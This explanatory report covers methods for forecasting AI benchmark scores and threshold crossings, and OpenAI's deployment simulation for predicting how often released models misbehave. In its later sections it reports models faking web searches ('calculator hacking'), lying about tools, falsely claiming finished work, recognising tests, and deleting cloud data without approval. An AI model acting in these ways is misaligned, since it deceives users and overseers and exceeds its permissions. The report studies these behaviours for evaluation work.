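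A change of pace is hard to detect both early and reliably. In simulations, one detector usually found a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that contained no change.

The scale also does not capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test with images, Google's models tended to beat their predicted scores and several of Anthropic's fell short. The bias in a forecast can therefore depend on which company builds the next leading model. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of very new benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet. That would make forecasts too low, as they were on Cybench.

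Ho and colleagues report the fit as R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for. R² averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The size of the error in points also depends on how spread out the scores are. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the typical error is about 13 points at the lower R² and 11 at the higher. For a forecast to have a nine-in-ten chance of being on the right side of a threshold, the predicted score would then have to be about 17 or 14 points away from it, respectively. Real forecasts would need larger margins, because these figures come from scores the formula had already been fitted to and leave out the error in forecasting C.

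### Language models as forecasters

Another approach is to describe an experiment to a language model and ask it to predict the result. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, collected 2,290 results from research papers and wrote a description of each test, leaving out dataset names and all numbers. From the description, which covered the task, the prompting method and the scoring, the model predicted a score from 0 to 100. In one case, GPT-5 predicted a score of 32 for how often GPT-4.1 would choose the right kind of method for solving certain equations, and the actual score was 21.7.

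On results published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions had a mean absolute error of 14.6 points, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. In a smaller comparison on 140 results, six graduate students and a professor were off by 19.6 points on average, and GPT-5 by 13.6. GPT-5's stated confidence also gave some indication of how large its error would be. When it predicted accuracy scores with high confidence, its error fell to 9.9 points.

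With errors of that size, GPT-5's forecast must be about 23 points from the threshold to fall on the right side nine times in ten, or 16 points when GPT-5 is highly confident. The human experts' forecasts would have to be 31 points away. Park and colleagues recommend the method for telling a test on which models score 40 to 50 from one on which they score about 80, but not for telling 73.2% from 74.0%. The predictions were also for new tests of existing models, mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they didn't require guessing how capable a future model would be. On the other hand, each prediction cost about one cent, and stronger forecasting models have appeared since.

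Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested newer models with FABench, a backtest of 287 yes-or-no questions about finance, politics, health, sport and other subjects. They posed every question as of 1 July 2026 and let the models search only material published before that date. The questions aren't specifically about benchmark scores, but many have thresholds. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter, so a forecast of no change would fall exactly on the threshold.

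The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4 on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50. A calibrated forecaster that gave the more likely outcome 78% on every question would score about the same, and one that gave it 90% would score 70. These scores are averages over easy and hard questions with different units, so they can't be converted into a margin in points. A user can instead act only when the model states a probability of 90% or more. How safe that is depends on the model's calibration. GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 5.8 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 11, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

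Search improved all eight models. On 54 questions that were also on Polymarket, a prediction market, the leading models did about as well as the market price. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. Wang and colleagues traced some failures to models that relied on a specific rumour over a newer official statement. Others came from a public consensus that was wrong, such as box-office forecasts that all overestimated a film's opening. A forecaster who searches for opinions about the next AI model could easily pick up a shared bias in the same way.

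### When the answer leaks into the backtest

A backtest is only informative if the forecaster doesn't know the result. This is hard to guarantee with a language model, which may have read about the outcome in training or find it through search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the result can leak to the model.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. One dataset contained only questions that had settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had settled early, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions about AI milestones are especially prone to this problem. If a backtest run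 in 2026 is limited to settled questions and includes one on whether any model will reach 90% on some test by the end of 2028, some model must already have done so.

Search tools also leak later information, even with a date limit, because websites update old pages without changing the date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only through the pandemic. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5's built-in search could turn up about 70% of the papers containing the results it was supposed to predict, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from papers released in September 2025, before search engines had indexed them. Its mean error was 14.0 points, close to its error in the main test,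 which suggests that leakage did little to lower the error there.

A model's training data may include information about events after the developer's stated cutoff. GPT-4o's official cutoff is October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting that month between the American and Chinese presidents. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They suggest testing only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

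FABench uses a language model to judge whether the text of each web page was public before the forecast date. The model sees neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues repeated the check on 3,087 pages with more reasoning and found 14 that had passed the first time despite containing later information. They also ran the forecasting models without search, and the best scored only 55, so none appeared to remember the outcomes. However, they acknowledge that some questions were written by people or software with access to the outcomes.

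A small leak of answers into a backtest can make a method look much better at near-threshold forecasts than it is. Suppose a method picks the right side of the threshold 58% of the time without leaks, and one question in ten reveals its answer. The method's success rate in the backtest will be about 62%, which raises its apparent advantage over a coin toss by half, from 8 percentage points to 12.

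Extrapolating scores with a fitted curve avoids most of these problems, but hindsight can still affect a backtest. Pimpale and colleagues calculated PC-1 using only the data available at each stage of their backtest. For Elo, they list a single rating per model, which appears to include votes from comparisons with models released later. They also knew before they began that S-curves had fitted earlier benchmarks well. Hindsight could not affect their forecasts for January 2026, because they published them before the results existed.

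## Surveys and tournaments on AI milestones

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey for 2025 that 421 people answered, with questions about benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern. The survey closed on 20 January of that year, so respondents could not use hindsight. Unlike a fitted curve, they could consider news about unreleased models and which benchmarks developers cared about most.

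| Benchmark | Score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |

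On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts have an RMSE of 12.3 points, compared with 41 for a no-change baseline, or 35 if that baseline starts from o3's announced scores. The respondents therefore knew a good deal about the coming year. But with errors of that size, a forecast would have to be about 16 points from a threshold to fall on the correct side nine times in ten. Because the estimate rests on only four errors, the typical error could be anywhere from 7 to 35 points.

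Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecasts covered two of the same benchmarks as the survey and were slightly closer on both, with an RMSE of 12 points against the survey's 15. Two results are too few to establish that curve-based forecasts are more accurate than survey forecasts.

The worst miss, on Cybench, has several possible causes. Epoch AI concludes from respondents' stated reasons that many hadn't extrapolated existing trends. Many also expected developers not to publicize high scores on a hacking benchmark, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do. The survey also gave respondents a starting score that was too low. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey listed the best score as 35% because AI Digest's staff didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's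 o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

### How far apart the forecasters were

About half of individual forecasts fall on each side of the median. If a threshold is very close to the median, respondents split almost evenly over which side of the threshold the result will fall on, no matter how accurate the median turns out to be.

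The median forecast for FrontierMath was the most accurate of the four percentage benchmarks, but it combined two groups whose separate medians were both far from the result. According to Epoch AI, the median was "around 30%" too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and "around 10%" too high among those who answered after. These are presumably percentage points, since AI Digest notes that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier group's median. That puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The typical early respondent would therefore have wrongly predicted a result below a 30% threshold, and the typical late respondent a result above a 45% threshold. The combined median of 40% depended partly on how many people answered before and after the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 early and 275 late forecasters on the survey's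 leaderboard.

Forecasts for RE-Bench ranged from below 0.9 to above 1.2. A few exceeded 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest achievable score on the benchmark's seven tasks.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 127 and 149 people did so for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
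|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |

The average is about 81%, almost exactly what it should be. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because all the intervals for a benchmark are tested against the same outcome, so there are at most five independent tests. Respondents did worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where 58% of intervals contained the outcome.

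An interval can be well calibrated but still too wide to help near a threshold. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, ran the survey's OSWorld question with 11 forecasters. In June 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 72.3%, with a quarter of the probability below 62.9% and a quarter above 82.3%. On a bell curve, those quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 14 points, an 80% interval from 54% to 91%, and a 56% chance of reaching 70%. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had given similar odds early in the year in a market of the same name, where the bins from 70% upwards added up to 58%. That is also the developer's chance of crossing 50% on the hacking test when it forecasts 52%.

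A crowd's combined forecast is wider when each person is more uncertain and when people disagree more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a monthly survey of AI experts, reports that each source accounts for about half of the variation. If that split applies to the variance, the combined forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own. After seeing the other answers, an expert who is no better informed than the rest should therefore be less sure whether the result will cross a nearby threshold.

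### Outcomes that changed after publication

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Traders in Manifold's main market on the question had noticed that the benchmark's leaderboard showed only one class of entries by default, while the question counted any AI system, which may be why the higher score was easy to miss. The traders also debated whether a system that explores ten possible courses of action breaks the rule against grading several attempts and keeping the best.

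A forecaster asked whether the best score would reach 70% would have given a 21% chance based on the survey's median of 60% and a typical error of 12.3 points, but a 56% chance based on the Metaculus forecast.

| Outcome | Does it reach 70%? | Brier score for 21% | Brier score for 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.3% | no | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 72.6% | yes | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two forecasters. Against the corrected score, the Metaculus forecast is almost exact instead of 6 points too high, and the survey's error rises from 6 points to 13. Manifold's market did have a boundary at 70%. It resolved to the bin from 70% to 80%, but would have resolved to the bin below under the older figure.

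According to Epoch AI, OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the benchmark's tasks in a July 2025 update, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. On Manifold, forecasters argued over whether scores on the new version, OSWorld-Verified, should count. One trader found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 8 points higher on the new version than on the old, while an OpenAI system given 100 steps scored about 5 points lower. Eli Lifland, who decided how the survey's questions were settled, at first favoured estimating a score for the original benchmark, but traders later concluded that results on the new version counted.

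RE-Bench has a similar weakness. The question covered all seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five. If the model had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its overall score would have been below the median forecast of 1.1. The top Cybench result also came from an incomplete test. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Failing the omitted task would have lowered its score from 82% to 80%.

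Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how many attempts the question allows. AI Digest did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have passed a 70% threshold, because it understood that OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. The best score it did count at the end of 2024 was 62%.

### Contests from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks for 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that for 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems created by Steinhardt's group, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the actual score was 68%.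 Both results were far out in the tails of their forecasts, although Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in video, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

Google published the 50.3% MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question settled. The previous best was about 7%. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the contest's best-known underestimate would have been an overestimate of about 6 points, and a question with any threshold between 7% and 50% would have settled the other way. The forecasters had still misjudged how fast the field was moving.

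Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022 with the results for June 2023. The MATH outcome, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. Metaculus did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that added about 10 points, but it used training data that the contest's rules excluded. If the threshold had been 75%, that rule would have determined whether it was met.

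Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Four were about AI performance. One of these concerned QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and another asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which systems achieved in July 2025.

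| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances that forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. Progress on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad had common causes, so such low averages are more likely to occur by chance than these figures suggest. Even so, this is the clearest evidence of a bias in one direction in any of these contests.

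The bias was specific to AI. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts' median forecast for carbon capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat algorithms that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms, but a no-change forecast would have failed on the AI questions.

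In 2023, Metaculus analysed its own record on AI questions, partly in reply to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance". Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. A calibrated forecaster who always gave the likelier answer 71% would score about the same, so the forecasts were informative but far from decisive. Metaculus found that the forecasts clearly beat naive baselines and that forecasters did better on questions with numerical answers. However, if 30% of the yes-or-no questions settled as yes, always saying 30% would score 0.21.

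### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has since made forecasts on harder benchmarks. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

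The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the post points out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one. The 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, so it was off by about three. At a score of 33% on 15 problems, the standard error is 12 percentage points. The question resolves on the best score from any set of problems, so a high score due to luck would count in full.

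In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

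The May measurement of 3.1 hours is within half an hour of all three medians, but the forecasts were for December. The question counts the longest horizon of the year, so later models can raise the result but not lower it. The experts' median implies that the record would double about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December. The May result suggests that the panel's medians were too low, unless progress was about to slow sharply. It is strong evidence only that the panel was right to expect a large increase.

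The result also provides little evidence of the panel's ability to predict whether a nearby threshold will be crossed. Mythos passed 3 hours by six minutes, far less than the uncertainty in any time horizon estimate. If METR revised the figure down by 20%, as it did for some models in March, it would fall to about 2.5 hours, below the threshold.

In the panel's next survey, in May and June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this near miss didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

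AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions will be settled using end-of-year results. One question is how quickly METR's time horizons will double. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies that question, traders' median fell between 3.5 and 4 months. The settlement rule allows for a new set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, which someone may have to judge.

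Other markets have thresholds that METR can hardly measure. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders gave a 59% chance of a horizon above 19 hours, 53% above 20 hours and 45% above 21 hours. METR labels anything above 16 hours unreliable, so traders are partly betting on where its fitted curve will happen to land. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), which has a boundary at 12 hours, traders put 32% on the bin just below it and 36% on the bin just above. METR's March figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the lower bin would have won by one minute if no later model had done better.

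On 14 January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours in February, she guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours. She didn't take METR's estimate literally because its interval was wide, but with ten months left in the year, she no longer found her January median plausible.

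*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews the author's forecasts for ten tasks, five given about an 80% chance and five about 20%. AI systems had clearly completed two of the likelier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad. Several other forecasts were hard to settle. One was about whether AI would produce a publishable mathematics paper. AI had proved results that might merit a top journal, but critics doubted that it could write the papers unaided. By mid-August, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones in her other forecasts 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

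### Whether forecasters always underestimate progress

People who follow AI often say that forecasters always underestimate it. The 2022 tournament, the first year of Steinhardt's contest and the panel's forecasts for 2026 all support this. If the bias were reliable, a developer could correct for it.

The median forecast for 2025 was too high on SWE-bench Verified, nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Respondents underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did. Cotra, who came third, was too high on nearly every benchmark in 2025 but too low a few months into 2026. People who had just seen o3's jump on FrontierMath then expected too much progress.

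The respondents were an unusual group of forecasters. AI Digest recruited them largely through its own followers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group that expected slower progress might have underestimated all five benchmarks. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

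The time horizons also differed, from two or three years in the 2022 tournament to one year for most of the 2025 forecasts. A mistake about the pace of progress grows with time, so a bias measured over three years will be too large a correction for a forecast made a few months before a model's release.

The 2025 forecasts for the four benchmarks scored as percentages were 6.6 points too low on average. The four errors vary so much that they are compatible with a true bias anywhere from 13 points too high to 26 points too low. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have improved the forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

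For the developer with a forecast of 52%, the same correction would raise the chance of crossing the threshold from 58% to 82%. If its safeguard costs 70% of the loss it prevents, the safeguard is worth adopting only if the correction is justified, and there are too few 2025 results to establish the bias being corrected.

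## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

Once a model exists, its developer can test it to forecast how often it will mislead or harm users after release. Suppose the developer has promised to delay any model that gives dangerous advice in more than 10 of every 100,000 replies. The developer can't determine which side of that threshold the model will fall on by asking it a few hundred tricky questions, because the rate depends on what people actually ask. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, uses a random sample of past conversations instead.

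### How the simulation works

The developer samples conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the developer adds to the list of categories it tracks. A grader (another language model with fixed instructions) then labels every reply for each category. If the grader flags 16 of 200,000 replies for a category, the forecast for that category is 8 per 100,000. The developer records the forecast before releasing the model and doesn't change it afterward. It later runs the same grader on real replies to check the forecast.

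The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the data, so the study forecast only the three later releases, each in 20 categories of misbehavior, for a total of 60 forecasts. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

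The sample leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A model's rate of misbehavior could therefore be above a threshold in this sample but below it across all traffic, or the reverse.

Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is therefore less likely to do so in the simulated conversations.

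### What "outcome-blinded" means

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The two weeks over which they measured the real rates had already passed by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they call the new forecasts "outcome-blinded".

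Blinding stopped the team from adjusting the method until it matched the results. But the April forecasts don't show how much OpenAI could have known on release day, when it had only the less realistic simulation. Forty of the 60 forecasts, those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, are backtests that the team ran long after those models came out.

### How close the forecasts came

Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most errors were within a factor of 2 to 5. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times that.

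The correlation is a weak guide to whether a forecast will fall on the right side of a threshold. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common and which are rare. Even forecasts that were always exactly half the true rate would have a perfect correlation. For harassment, the forecasts for the three releases were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, a little over half the actual rates of 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. If the threshold had been 50, all three forecasts would have wrongly put the rate below it.

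The table gives half of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the five largest errors.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21, too low |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5, too low |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0, too low |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5, too low |
| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2, too low |
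| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7, too low |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5, too high |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4, too high |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04, too low |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

Sampling error can't explain the missed forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases in 200,000 replies, whereas the forecast corresponds to three or four. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

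Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 2, and all five were underestimates. If OpenAI had set a threshold at twice each forecast, the actual rate would have exceeded it in those five categories. No actual rate was less than half its forecast. So for GPT-5.4, a forecast well above a threshold was much more reliable than one well below it, although all 20 forecasts came from one release and one simulation and probably share some of their errors.

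Applying the crossing formula to the logarithms of these rates implies that a forecast must differ from a threshold by a factor of about 3 to be on the right side nine times in ten. Without calculator hacking, the factor is about 2. For the developer with a threshold of 10 per 100,000, a reassuring forecast would therefore be about 3 per 100,000 or lower, or about 5 or lower if calculator hacking is excluded.

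### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI's usual tests for harmful content consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave hateful answers to 5.7% of the test prompts for hateful content, but in only 0.039% of replies to ordinary users. Williams and colleagues forecast real rates from test results by fitting a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to data from the three earlier models, which is very few points for fitting a line.

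The simulation's forecasts beat these estimates in 6 of the 9 categories that both methods covered. Williams and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the simulation's average advantage in log-likelihood. They kept the size of each category's difference but varied which method it favoured, and recalculated the average for all 512 combinations. In 24 of them, the advantage was at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.047.

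They say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in how they had calculated the estimates from difficult prompts, and correcting it improved those estimates. The forecasts registered in March gave p = 0.13, and those from April gave p = 0.006 before the correction.

Nearly all of the simulation's advantage over the fitted lines comes from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 had failed none of the difficult prompts. A test with no failures gives little information about how rare failures will be, and the fitted lines predicted almost no cases in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

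The results for the direction of change were similar. Across the three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. But three of the cases that only the simulation got right were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was ahead by one. The no-change baseline was harder to beat than the difficult prompts.

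### Why the forecasts miss

Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, to separate errors caused by the simulated environment from those caused by changes in what users ask. These conversations are from the same period of use as the real rate, so any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the environment. Changes in what users ask must explain any gap between this simulation and the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

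These errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves the estimated rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, off by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be close to the true rate despite two faults, and fixing only one of them would make it less accurate.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed.

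A developer can also correct for a steady bias by comparing simulations of two models. OpenAI's simulations gave harassment rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4. This forecast is off by a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.74 for the uncorrected one, and would have been on the right side of a threshold of 50. But the correction isn't reliable. It would have raised the error for sexual content from 1.20 to 1.35, and would have lowered the typical error over the nine content categories only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

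Changes in traffic are harder to eliminate through engineering. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation reflects OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. A developer with a threshold of 10 could see a rate of 8 one week and 12 another without changing the model, so it has to specify the measurement period when it promises to stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues used the second and third weeks after release. They now think that simulating only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from the previous model's whole time in service.

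Coding agents are a harder case because they edit files and call other programs, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked a third to pick the real transcript from pairs containing one real and one simulated transcript. The third model chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had a copy of the code from the right date, the original transcript, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

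### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share them. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these chats with each of the three later models.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. With a threshold of 10 per 100,000, any WildChat forecast between about 4 and 24 would be close enough for an average error to cross the threshold. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

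External auditors are also at a disadvantage because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, which its graders read when looking for deception and similar behaviour. Without the reasoning, the average error on those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor could make forecasts this way for any company's models, but only the company could check the forecasts' accuracy, because only it can measure the rates in its private traffic.

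### Forecasts in later system cards

In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that developers should treat safety evaluations as forecasts and publish scorecards after release. OpenAI has published more forecasts, but according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates. The company says it will prioritize such checks in future cards.

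The card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4, but so much changed in between that the gap may be a poor measure of how the models differ. The developer could likewise cross a fixed threshold of 50 by changing how it measures violations.

OpenAI puts more weight on relative changes, comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5. It forecast that the new model would produce 40% more sexual content, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It flagged changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so some may be due to chance.

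The card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates on that model's own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. These figures cover only the simulated environment, and a full forecast must also account for changes in traffic.

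The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used for coding work inside OpenAI, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. This comparison is a rough check of the forecast against real behaviour.

### What the graders can see

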